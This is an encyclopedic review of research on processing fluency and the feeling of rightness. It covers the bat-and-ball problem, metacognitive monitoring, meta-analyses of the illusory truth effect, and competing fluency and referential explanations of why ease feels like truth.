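# Processing fluency and the feeling of rightness as misleading signals of truth

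## What are processing fluency and the feeling of rightness?

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, understands or retrieves information, and the feeling of that ease. The feeling of rightness is the degree to which the first answer that comes to mind feels correct. Psychologists study the two together because people rely on both when they decide whether to believe a claim or settle on an answer. Both feelings often accompany accuracy, but they can be just as strong when the claim is false or the answer is wrong. Most of the research uses trivia statements, word puzzles and short problems in arithmetic or logic. The results are also relevant to overseers, people who must decide whether to accept an AI system's output or action, often without being able to check it fully.

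### The bat-and-ball problem

A shop sells a bat and a ball for $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, and most of them give that answer. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat must cost $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

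Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the bat-and-ball problem the first item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three problems in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind, though the right one is easy to understand once explained. In an earlier explanation, quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Frederick and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman say that people answer 10 cents because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size.

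Frederick's respondents did far better on a problem with the same structure but less convenient numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Poor arithmetic therefore does not explain the errors on the bat-and-ball problem. No answer comes to mind immediately for the banana problem, so people calculate. People who missed the bat-and-ball problem also thought it was easier than people who solved it did. Those who answered 10 cents estimated that 92% of others would get it right, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62%. Frederick presumes that those who answered 5 cents had considered 10 cents and rejected it, and some had crossed it out in the margin.

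Frederick and Andrew Meyer, a marketing researcher in Hong Kong, later ran 59 studies that dealt mainly with this problem. In one control group, only 13% of participants solved it, according to *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), an economics blog post that quotes their paper at length. In eight of the experiments, they told participants that 10 cents is not the answer. Success rose by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many people still failed, including most people in some samples. Another experiment used larger prices. One group read that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and hardly anyone thought that these prices differed by $100. A second group had to work out the prices, and most arrived at the same pair, which was wrong. Three-quarters of the people who had produced those prices then defended them as $100 apart, as Meyer recounts in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having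 second thoughts*.

### Kinds of ease

Researchers name each kind of fluency after the mental process that is easy. Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing, which increases with sharp contrast, legible type or a familiar accent. Conceptual fluency is ease of understanding what something means, which depends on plain wording, a fitting context and what the person already knows. Retrieval fluency is ease of recalling something from memory. Answer fluency is the speed and ease with which a first answer to a problem comes to mind, and it matters most for the bat-and-ball problem. *Slower is not always better*, an analysis of response times on Frederick's test, found that people reached the wrong intuitive answer to that problem faster than others reached the correct one.

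Retrieval fluency can even outweigh the content of what a person retrieves. In a much-repeated experiment, psychologists ask some people to recall a few occasions when they behaved assertively and others to recall many. The second group recalls more evidence of assertiveness, yet its members tend to rate themselves as less assertive. They find it hard to come up with so many examples and take the difficulty as a sign that there cannot be many.

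These kinds of ease feel much alike. Someone who reads a sentence effortlessly cannot tell from the ease alone whether it comes from the typeface, the wording or having seen the sentence before. Researchers therefore often call all of them processing fluency.

Processing fluency is distinct from familiarity and coherence. Familiarity is the sense of having met something before. An earlier encounter makes material easier to process, but so do other things, and people confuse the causes. They "recognise" a new item when the display is especially clear, and they believe that a display was clearer or longer than it was when they have seen the item before. Coherence is how well the parts of a claim fit one another and what the person already believes. It raises conceptual fluency much as good print raises perceptual fluency. The three do not always occur together. A well-worn slogan may be familiar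 but make little sense, for example, and a sound proof is still coherent when poor handwriting makes it hard to read.

Repetition is the most studied way of increasing a statement's fluency without changing its content. People tend to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, whether or not the repeated statement is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

### Monitoring and control

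Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking and the control of effort that follows from it. Ackerman and Thompson, in *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), distinguish two levels of mental processes. Object-level processes carry out basic tasks such as perceiving, remembering and deciding. Meta-level processes monitor those tasks and direct effort accordingly. In their example, a visitor to Paris studies the Metro map before leaving the hotel. Reading the map and planning the route are object-level work. Her sense of how likely she is to find the station and her decision to take the map because she is unsure are both meta-level.

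They compare monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and can switch the furnace on or off. Monitoring also runs in the background, and it produces states of certainty or uncertainty that start or stop mental effort. A person who is confident in her answer acts on it, while one who doubts it hesitates, gathers more information or tries another approach. Someone who feels out of her depth may ask for help or give up.

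The feeling of rightness comes early in this process, with the first answer. If the person keeps working, she keeps estimating whether each candidate answer is correct, and she ends with some level of confidence in the one she chose. She may also have a feeling of error, the sense that something went wrong. Researchers measure the feeling of rightness with the two-response procedure, in which people give a quick answer, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider without a time limit.

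People who could solve the bat-and-ball problem may stop at 10 cents because they have a strong feeling of rightness about that answer. Ackerman and Thompson mention that the feeling may instead be weak but still meet the modest standard the person has set, or that the person may not care enough about the answer to spend more time on it. We can't distinguish between these explanations from an error rate alone.

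The thermostat comparison makes monitoring seem more direct than it is. A thermostat contains a thermometer that measures the temperature it regulates, but monitoring involves no direct measure of accuracy. A person who could directly detect that 10 cents was wrong would hardly need a feeling about it. People instead infer how well they are doing from cues such as how fast the answer came and how familiar the material looks, usually without noticing that they are inferring anything.

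An experiment that Ackerman and Thompson report supports this account. Participants saw anagrams, equations and word-association puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The experimenters varied only the delay between problem and solution. Participants accepted solutions more often after a delay of 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were correct. Much of the other evidence on fluency and confidence is correlational, so it could arise because easy problems are both quick to answer and likely to be answered correctly. In this experiment, the experimenters set the delay, and it was unrelated to whether the solution was correct.

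Many psychologists describe the bat-and-ball error in terms of two kinds of thinking, a fast, effortless kind (System 1) that produces the answer 10 cents and a slow, effortful kind (System 2) that could correct it. Others propose a single kind of process, or several that run in parallel. Byrd points out in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that the problem doesn't fit the two-system account perfectly, since people often know exactly how they got 10 cents. The feeling of rightness has a place in all of these theories, because each must explain when a person stops thinking.

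### Feelings as evidence

Feelings-as-information theory explains how an irrelevant feeling can influence a judgement. Psychologists developed it to account for the influence of moods and later extended it to feelings of ease and difficulty. The theory holds that people treat their feelings as a source of information like any other, in effect asking themselves how they feel about what they are judging. But people notice a feeling more readily than its source. Unless something draws their attention to the source, they assume that the feeling is about whatever they are judging.

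Misattribution is the mistake of taking a feeling that has one cause as evidence of something else. For example, someone in a low mood on a rainy day will judge unrelated matters more negatively. A reader who struggles with a text in a bad font may blame the difficulty on the argument.

The theory also predicts when a feeling should stop influencing judgement, and experiments largely support this. Once people realise that the weather is causing their mood, or the font their difficulty, the feeling loses most or all of its effect on their judgement. Conversely, people who find recall easy despite music they believe is distracting give that ease more weight than usual, because they expected the music to make recall harder.

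People rely more on these feelings when they are short of time, busy with a second task or indifferent to the outcome, and pay more attention to content when the question matters to them. Changes in ease also affect people more than a constant level of ease does. For example, a smooth sentence makes a stronger impression after several awkward ones than in a uniformly smooth text.

### Cue validity, calibration and effect size

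Whether it is a mistake to trust a feeling depends on the setting. Cue validity is how well a signal, such as ease, predicts accuracy in a given environment. Suppose a student answers 100 ordinary quiz questions. She answers 60 quickly and gets 48 of those (80%) right. She gets 20 of the 40 slow ones (50%) right, so speed is a useful cue for her. Now suppose she answers 100 trick questions, and only 12 of her 60 quick answers (20%) are right, while the slow ones stay at 50%. Her quick answers may feel the same as before, but in this environment speed is a sign of error.

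Real tasks also differ in whether the feeling matches their difficulty. Problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind are harder than problems that suggest only one, and people correctly feel less sure about them. With anagrams, the feeling can be misleading. Ackerman and Thompson cite the finding that people expect a pronounceable scramble such as HIWEN to be easier to solve than HNWEI, but pronounceable scrambles are harder.

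Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often she is right. If she says she is 80% sure of each of ten answers and eight are correct, she is perfectly calibrated on that set. If only five are correct, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023), 59 students at Heidelberg took Frederick's three reflection problems and a ten-question general knowledge quiz, then estimated their own scores. They slightly underestimated their quiz scores, guessing 5.92 on average when they had 6.64 right. But they overestimated their scores on the reflection problems, guessing 2.41 (about 80%) when they had 1.86 (62%) right.

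Calibration differs from what researchers call resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A person can be overconfident about all her answers and still feel surer of the right ones. Mata found some resolution among students. They were less confident in their wrong answers to the reflection problems than in their correct ones, though about as confident as they were in their correct answers to the quiz. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), by De Neys and colleagues, reports that people who answered 10 cents were less confident than they were on a control version of the problem without the trap. Making the error therefore seems to lower people's confidence somewhat, but not enough to make most people reconsider.

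Effect size g allows a comparison between studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. For two separate groups with N participants in all, a common form is

g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

where M₁ and M₂ are the two averages. Imagine that one group rates repeated statements at 4.6 on a seven-point scale of truth, that another rates new statements at 4.0, and that the standard deviation is 1.2. The raw ratio is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. With ten people in each group the correction brings g down to 0.48, and with 200 in each it changes almost nothing. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means that about 69% of the ratings in the higher group lie above the average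 of the lower group. It does not give the share of people who move from disbelief to belief, which also depends on where their ratings started.

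## How much does repetition raise the judged truth of a claim?

Researchers still follow the outline of the first experiment on the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people a list of 60 statements and had them rate their confidence that each one was true or false. The list consisted of plausible but obscure statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote a true one, "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and a false one, "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). Participants returned twice, at two-week intervals, to rate lists that mixed statements they had already seen with new ones. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were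 true or false, while their ratings of the others did not change.

### The standard experiment

Most later studies separate the first reading from the test. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) describe a typical version in *The Trajectory of Truth*. They had 77 British adults rate 240 trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They kept the 64 true and 64 false statements with average ratings closest to the middle of the scale, so that people would have to guess whether they were true.

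A new group of participants then read 64 of these statements, half of them true, and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport. The researchers did not yet ask whether the statements were true, since people who have already given a truth rating may try to repeat it. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the truth of 16 statements they had just read and 16 they had not, in random order. Each statement was repeated for some participants and new for others, so differences between the statements could not explain the result. Repeated statements received an average rating of 4.80 and new ones 4.12, so the illusory truth effect in that test was 0.68 points.

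### The average effect and its reliability

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They excluded studies in which people encountered a statement several times before the test, so their estimate of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) describes the effect of a single earlier exposure. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64% of those for repeated statements lie above the average for new ones.

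That figure includes a correction for signs of publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than failed ones. Small studies give erratic estimates, so some should find no effect or a reversed one by chance, but Ye and colleagues found far fewer such results than they would expect. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) counted 129 studies that reported an overall test of the effect, and 124 of them (96%) found it. Even if the effect is real in every one of those settings, a success rate that high would require studies with a 96% chance of detecting it. Estimates of that chance for psychology as a whole are below 50%. The unpublished studies in their collection succeeded about as often as the published ones, which is hard to explain if journals were simply rejecting failed studies.

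To correct for the missing results, Ye and colleagues fitted a line that relates each effect size to the square of its standard error (SE), a measure of its imprecision:

g = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

The estimate b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. An earlier meta-analysis, from 2010, did not make this correction and estimated the effect at about half a standard deviation.

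The correction is less accurate when studies differ a lot in their true effects, as these do. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate a missing standard deviation for 136 of the 366 effect sizes, and other reasonable guesses put the result anywhere from 0.35 to 0.44. The team behind the systematic map abandoned its own planned meta-analysis because so many papers left out the necessary numbers. The second decimal place of 0.37 therefore deserves little trust, but the evidence that the effect exists is stronger. *The Trajectory of Truth* was a Registered Report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data, and it found the effect at every delay it tested.

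The variation between settings matters more in practice than the exact average. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, calculated from the variances that Ye and colleagues report. If the effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.37, roughly two-thirds of them would fall between −0.08 and 0.82, and about a fifth would be below zero. Some of the negative effects come from experiments that marked statements as false at the first reading, where repetition lowered belief on average. The design features the team recorded account for about 37% of the variation between studies.

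One of those features is the type of item. The effect was 0.41 for standard statements, which are mostly trivia, and 0.17 for items that looked like news headlines on social media. It was 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, but that estimate is based on only 12 effect sizes. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers who use headlines often don't choose ambiguous ones, and that the headline format may make readers more skeptical. Either would weaken the effect of repetition.

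Repetition had an effect of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not reliable once the analysis controlled for other features of the studies. Repetition therefore makes people more willing to accept a claim without making them noticeably better at separating true claims from false ones.

### From effect sizes to answers

An effect size in standard deviations is hard to picture. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, make a more concrete estimate possible. Their database holds individual responses from 59 studies and 12,249 participants. In 20 of the experiments, people simply answered "true" or "false", and for these Lesche and Stump fitted the model

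log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.36 + 0.63x

where p is the probability that an average participant calls an average statement true. The variable x is −½ for a new statement and +½ for a repeated one. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the value on the right.

For a new statement, the right-hand side is 0.36 − 0.315 = 0.045, which gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.045), or about 51%. For a repeated statement, it is 0.36 + 0.315 = 0.675, which gives about 66%. This participant would therefore call about 51 of 100 new statements true, or about 66 if she had read them all once before. If half the statements are false and repetition has the same effect on true and false ones, seven or eight of the 15 additional "true" judgments are wrong.

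The effect of repetition varies more between people than between experiments or statements. The average coefficient is 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.67 between people, 0.29 between experiments and 0.16 between statements. Someone one standard deviation above the average would judge 43% of new statements true and 73% of repeated ones, while someone one standard deviation below would judge 59% of new statements true and 58% of repeated ones. If the coefficients follow a bell curve, about one person in six would have a coefficient below zero. The British study used a cruder method and found a similar pattern, with 483 of its 567 participants (85%) rating repeated statements higher on average than new ones. Attempts to explain these differences by personality or ability have had mixed results.

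The database covers only studies with openly available data, so its averages may not match those of the whole literature. But its ratings on graded scales come from far more people and show the same order. Differences are largest between people and smallest between statements.

### More repetitions and longer delays

Advertisers and politicians repeat claims many times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, asking each time how interesting the statement was. A week later, participants rated the truth of those statements and new ones on a six-point scale.

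| Earlier exposures | Average rating, experiment 1 | Average rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first exposure accounts for about half of the total rise in each experiment. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning that each repetition adds less than the one before but ratings keep rising. A logarithmic curve fit better than a straight line, but it may overstate the effect of later repetitions. Such a curve drawn through the first and last ratings of the second experiment predicts 3.90 after a single exposure, well below the 4.26 that participants gave. Differences beyond nine exposures were not statistically significant, but the final samples had only 51 and 57 people, so it is unclear whether ratings level off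 completely.

Repetition can also work against a speaker. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who put the same sentence about microcredit into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the sentence more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which counteracted the gain in belief.

The British study again provides the best evidence on delay, because it tested the same people four times with the same procedure. Each time, participants rated a different set of repeated and new statements. They rated the repeated statements truer than the new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements stayed at about 4.1, so the decline came entirely from lower ratings of the repeated ones.

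The British experiment changed only the delay, so it deserves more weight on this question than earlier research, which had suggested that delay made no difference. The 2010 meta-analysis found no relationship, and Ye and colleagues found no steady trend, with effects of 0.46 for immediate tests, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after longer gaps. But those figures compare different studies, which also differ in their tasks and materials. How much of the effect survives at any given point is less certain. In Hassan and Barber's two experiments, one exposure still raised truth ratings by 0.51 and 0.62 points after a week, on a shorter scale, though with far smaller samples.

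### Confidence

Repetition makes people surer of their answers as well as more likely to say "true". In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) analysed 29,490 judgements by 247 participants in three data sets. Participants sorted statements by topic, waited ten minutes, and then judged 30 old and 30 new statements as true or false. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 (very uncertain) to 6 (very certain). They did the same with other statements a week later.

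At the ten-minute test, average confidence was between 2.7 and 3.0 for new statements and 0.62 to 0.75 points higher for repeated ones. After a week, the difference was 0.15 to 0.30 points. At ten minutes, repetition made participants more confident in both answers, by 0.23 to 0.41 points when they called a statement false and by 0.67 to 0.89 points when they called it true.

These effects did not differ systematically between true and false statements. If repetition makes both seem truer to a similar degree, people's overall accuracy on an evenly mixed list stays about the same while their confidence rises, which worsens their calibration.

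### Very implausible claims

Researchers disagree about whether repetition can make an absurd claim more believable. In 2018 Pennycook and colleagues reported that repetition raised belief in fake news headlines but not in extremely implausible statements, such as the claim that the earth is a perfect square. In 2022 Lacassagne and colleagues reported that it did raise the judged truth of highly implausible statements.

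Much of the disagreement comes from how belief is measured. Almost everyone rates an absurd claim at the bottom of the scale, and a small change in belief may not change that rating. In the true/false model from the Truth Effect Database, repetition usually raises the log odds of a "true" answer by 0.63. If it did the same for a statement that 2% of people call true when it is new, the share would rise to 3.7%. An experiment could easily miss that gain of less than two percentage points, although the same increase in log odds adds 15 points for an ordinary trivia statement.

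*Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026) raises the same concern about conspiracy theories. An earlier study had found a smaller repetition effect for conspiracy statements than for trivia, but participants also found the conspiracy statements less plausible from the start and rated them farther from the midpoint.

The calculation assumes that repetition has an equally strong effect on every claim, which is part of what the two sides dispute. People might reject an absurd claim outright, regardless of how easy it is to process. But a coarse scale could miss a small effect, so the positive finding is stronger evidence here than the null result. Either way, the great majority of people would still reject the claim after one more exposure.

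### Beyond trivia and Western samples

Three-quarters of the 181 studies in the systematic map used trivia, and more than half tested students. All the published studies came from 12 Western countries. Ye and colleagues searched five years later and still found only one article from Asia and one from South America, so nobody knows whether the effect is as large outside Western countries.

Some other limits look less serious. Experiments nearly always repeat a statement word for word, while people usually meet a claim again in different words. But the 16 effect sizes for paraphrased statements were no smaller than the rest. Online studies gave much the same results as in-person studies.

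The choice of statements is a bigger problem. Researchers pick trivia because participants have no opinion about it and can't work out the answer, which leaves them little to judge by except a vague sense of ease. The British team warns that its results may not extend to topics on which people hold strong beliefs. For a news story seen once before, the effect is probably closer to the 0.17 found for headlines than to 0.37, and it may be smaller still if the reader saw the story weeks ago. For an obscure factual claim that someone has read several times in the past day, 0.37 may be too low.

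## Why does ease feel like truth, and when is it a sound guide?

People believe a trivia statement more after reading it a second time, even though the second reading gives them no new evidence for it. Psychologists have two main explanations. According to the fluency account, the second reading is easier, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. According to referential theory, the first reading connects the statement's concepts in memory, and people judge truth by those connections. The two explanations overlap a good deal, and they differ most clearly over ease that doesn't come from memory, such as the ease of reading dark print on a white background.

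### The fluency account

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who don't remember first reading it. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe a 1992 experiment in which Begg and colleagues attributed half of their statements to men and half to women. They told participants that one sex made only true statements and the other only false ones. Participants later rated the statements labelled false as truer than new ones. If they had remembered who made each statement, they would have rejected the false ones, so a cruder process than recollection must have raised their belief.

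The fluency account says that people treat ease as a sign of truth, and psychologists have offered several explanations for why they do. One is that an easy statement feels familiar, so people assume they have heard it somewhere and that it is probably right. Another is that easy processing is pleasant and the pleasantness carries over to the statement. Pleasantness can't be the whole explanation, because repetition also makes people more likely to believe unfavourable claims. In an experiment that Brashier and Marsh (2019) report in *Judging Truth*, repetition raised belief both in favourable claims, such as that Granada has a lower divorce rate than the rest of Spain, and in unfavourable ones, such as that its rate is higher. Favourable claims did seem somewhat truer overall, so pleasantness may be a separate influence.

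Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people learn to use ease as a cue to truth because, over a lifetime, the statements they process easily turn out to be true more often than others. If that is right, ease should be a sound guide when claims resemble the ones people learned from, and with different experience, people should learn to interpret it differently.

### Referential theory

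In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) explain why repeated statements seem true by looking at what they refer to in memory. Someone who reads that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials has some memory of capybaras, marsupials and size. The first reading links these memories, the statement's references, into a small network. When the statement comes up again, the links are already there and agree with its claim, so it seems true. Belief should therefore depend on how many references a statement has in memory and how well they fit together. Three of Unkelbach and Rom's five experiments found that both mattered.

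The theory also implies that a new statement should seem more credible if it shares references with statements a person has already read. Unkelbach and Rom found this in their fourth experiment. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) extends this to conclusions that people had never read but could infer from what they had read. For example, someone who reads that river A is longer than river B, and that B is longer than river C, might later find it more believable that A is longer than C.

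These results do not rule out the fluency account, because concepts a person has recently linked are also easier to think about. Other findings are just as ambiguous. Brashier and Marsh describe a study in which people read statements such as "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes open". A week later, the opposite claim, that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed, seemed truer to them than a new statement did. They attribute this to people forgetting the detail and going by how easily they can think about crocodiles and sleep. A referential theorist could reply that the network also lost the detail.

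Referential theory and the simplest fluency account make different predictions in two situations. The first is when a repeated statement has no coherent references in memory, a condition Unkelbach and Rom designed their fifth experiment around. Referential theory predicts that repetition will not make such a statement seem truer, while the fluency account predicts that it will, because the words are still easier to read the second time. The second is when a statement is easy to read only because of how it looks. Here the fluency account predicts more belief, while referential theory gives no reason to expect it.

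### Colour contrast

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) ran the first well-known test of this kind. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones such as Osorno in Chile. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants called the highly visible statements true more often than chance would predict, while their judgments of the less visible ones were at chance level.

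The effect was small, at d = 0.13 (d is g without the correction for small samples), according to Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*. Repetition has an average effect of 0.37, according to Ye and colleagues. The 2015 paper also lists much larger effects of contrast, including 0.51 from Hansen and colleagues (2008) and 1.09 to 1.65 from Unkelbach. But Unkelbach's participants had just been trained to associate contrast with truth or falsehood, so we can learn little from his figures about untrained readers.

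Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on the one by Hansen and colleagues. Participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones, so the change in colour did make reading easier, but it had no effect on whether they judged the statements true. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

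People also seem willing to stop using contrast as a cue. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context*, varied whether participants had to remember a string of letters while judging statements, and whether the instructions asked for first impressions or careful judgement. Participants who had no memory task and were asked to judge carefully still rated repeated statements 1.03 points higher than new ones on a seven-point scale, a large difference, though smaller than in the other groups. In a second experiment, which used contrast instead of repetition, the effect reversed in the same condition.

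Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, ran two experiments in which they repeated the content of statements in different words, so that little of the original appearance remained, and separately varied the contrast. Some participants judged whether the statements were true and others how attractive they looked. Repeated content had more influence on judgements of truth, and contrast had more influence on judgements of attractiveness. The change in contrast was therefore strong enough to affect people's judgements, which makes it unlikely that contrast has less effect on judgements of truth simply because experimenters have used a weak version of it and a strong version of repetition. Participants gave contrast less weight when judging truth, which suggests that they can partly tell one kind of ease from another when both vary at once.

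### Photographs and rhyme

A photograph can make a claim easier to think about without providing any evidence for it. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) recruited 208 people online for the first of eight experiments in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*. After some easy practice items, each person judged 24 difficult claims, such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". A third of the claims came with a related photograph (a bowl of macadamia nuts), a third with an unrelated one (a trash can) and a third with none.

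Related photographs made people more inclined to answer "true" than no photograph (d = 0.20) or an unrelated one (d = 0.16). Unrelated photographs made almost no difference. The photographs did not consistently affect how well people distinguished true claims from false ones. Two more experiments, which changed only the practice items, produced the same pattern.

It is less certain that ease is the reason. Newman and her colleagues suggest two processes, and both could be at work. A photograph may help related thoughts come to mind, which is a form of conceptual fluency. People may also search the picture for support. Someone who sees a thermometer beside the claim that it contains liquid magnesium might think that the liquid looks metallic and that magnesium is a metal. This would be poor reasoning, but it would not require any feeling of ease.

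Pictures do not always have this effect. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, uninformative pictures did not change how true participants judged statements to be. Participants relied only on whether the statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. The researchers suggest that the feeling a picture produces may be too weak to matter when people have a better basis for judgment.

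Rhyme is the most memorable of these demonstrations but has less evidence behind it. In 2000 McGlone and Tofighbakhsh replaced a word in rhyming aphorisms to remove the rhyme, changing "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Participants, who each saw only one version of a saying, judged the rhyming versions more accurate. The advantage shrank when the experimenters told participants to separate a saying's meaning from its poetic form. A rhyming proverb may also sound like traditional wisdom, which would give people a reason besides ease to trust it. Later researchers found no significant difference in credibility between rhyming and non-rhyming advertising slogans when they asked people about the slogans' content.

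### Easier than what?

In later experiments, Newman and her colleagues changed the mix of items. Related photographs raised belief in claims when participants also saw claims with no photographs, and unrelated photographs, mixed in the same way, lowered it. Neither effect appeared when each participant saw only one kind of item. The photographs were the same, so the effects depended on how easy a claim seemed compared with the others.

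Brashier and Marsh report that repetition also increases belief most when people judge repeated and new statements in the same list. Newman and colleagues cite research in which the effect disappeared when one group saw only repeated statements and another saw only new ones. If every statement is about equally easy to process, ease gives a person no reason to believe one more than another.

People seem to compare the ease they feel with the ease they expected. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams that shows this in memory. Participants read ordinary words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, and later said which items they had seen before. They processed the ordinary words fastest, but most often mistakenly "recognised" new items like HENSION. People expect to read ordinary words easily, but they are surprised when a meaningless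 string reads smoothly, and they explain the surprise by assuming they have seen the string before.

Hansen and colleagues extended this idea to truth by showing people high-contrast statements after a run of less legible ones. Aktepe and Heck could not reproduce that result, so the evidence that comparison affects judgements of truth now comes mainly from studies of repetition and photographs. If ease does work by comparison, the averages in the research literature, which come mostly from mixed lists, may overstate how much a person would believe a source whose sentences are all equally easy to process.

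### What repetition changes during a decision

A higher share of "true" answers can come about in several ways. A person might find more support for the statement while thinking about it, or might lean towards "true" before thinking at all. The diffusion model separates these possibilities by using response times as well as answers. It treats the decision as a running total that noisy evidence pushes up towards "true" or down towards "false", and the person answers when the total reaches one of two limits. If the limits are at 0 and a, the total starts at z and the noise has a variance of 1, the model gives

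P("true") = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

where v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence pushes the total towards "true". When v is zero, the probability is simply z / a. The model adds a nondecision time for everything else, such as reading the words and pressing the key.

Suppose the upper limit is 2. With no drift and a start at 1, halfway, the person answers "true" half the time. Raising the drift rate to 0.1 increases this to 55%, and so does moving the start to 1.1 with no drift. Only the response times show which change occurred. Moving the start closer to "true" makes "true" answers faster than "false" ones, while drift from the halfway point leaves them equally fast.

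In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to 75 people's judgements of repeated and new statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition raised the drift rate, shortened the nondecision time and produced a bias towards "true". All three effects were smaller after a week. The researchers take the shorter nondecision time as a sign of perceptual fluency and the higher drift rate as a sign of conceptual fluency.

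In a second experiment, 81 people first read a question and then judged a one-word answer to it, which let the researchers time the reading separately. People read repeated questions faster and were still biased towards "true". Repetition no longer affected the drift rate when the model used only the time spent on the answer, but it did when the model used the total time. The researchers propose that people begin to gather evidence while still reading the question. This is plausible, but the drift result depends on how one divides the time, and the samples were modest.

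The contrast experiments and the work on paraphrases suggest that the meaning of a repeated statement matters more than its appearance. This favours referential theory over the simplest fluency account, in which every source of ease has the same effect. But a fluency account limited to ease of understanding fits the same results. A higher drift rate does not distinguish between these two explanations either, since it could come from easier understanding or from more coherent references, and coherent references would themselves make a statement easier to understand.

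### Learning that ease means false

Unkelbach tested whether people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth by trying to teach them the opposite. Participants first sorted easy statements, such as "Sunlight contains ultraviolet radiation" and "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", into true and false and received feedback on each answer. For one group, every true statement appeared in low contrast and every false one in high contrast. Participants then judged difficult statements, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah", without feedback. This group called hard-to-read statements true more often than easy-to-read ones. Participants trained with true statements in high contrast showed the usual tendency to call the easy-to-read ones true more often.

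Unkelbach's third experiment trained people with colour contrast and tested them with repetition, to check whether they had only learned a rule about colours, such as that pale text is true. The reversal carried over, and people judged new statements truer than repeated ones. This suggests that they had learned something about ease in general.

Silva and her colleagues found that people's association of repetition with truth was harder to reverse than their association of high contrast with truth. They gave 45 undergraduates 60 training statements in which either repetition or high contrast signalled falsehood. In a second experiment, they trained people with contrast alone, then varied both contrast and repetition in the test. Participants applied the reversed rule to contrast but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a short training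 session cannot undo an association that people have reinforced all their lives.

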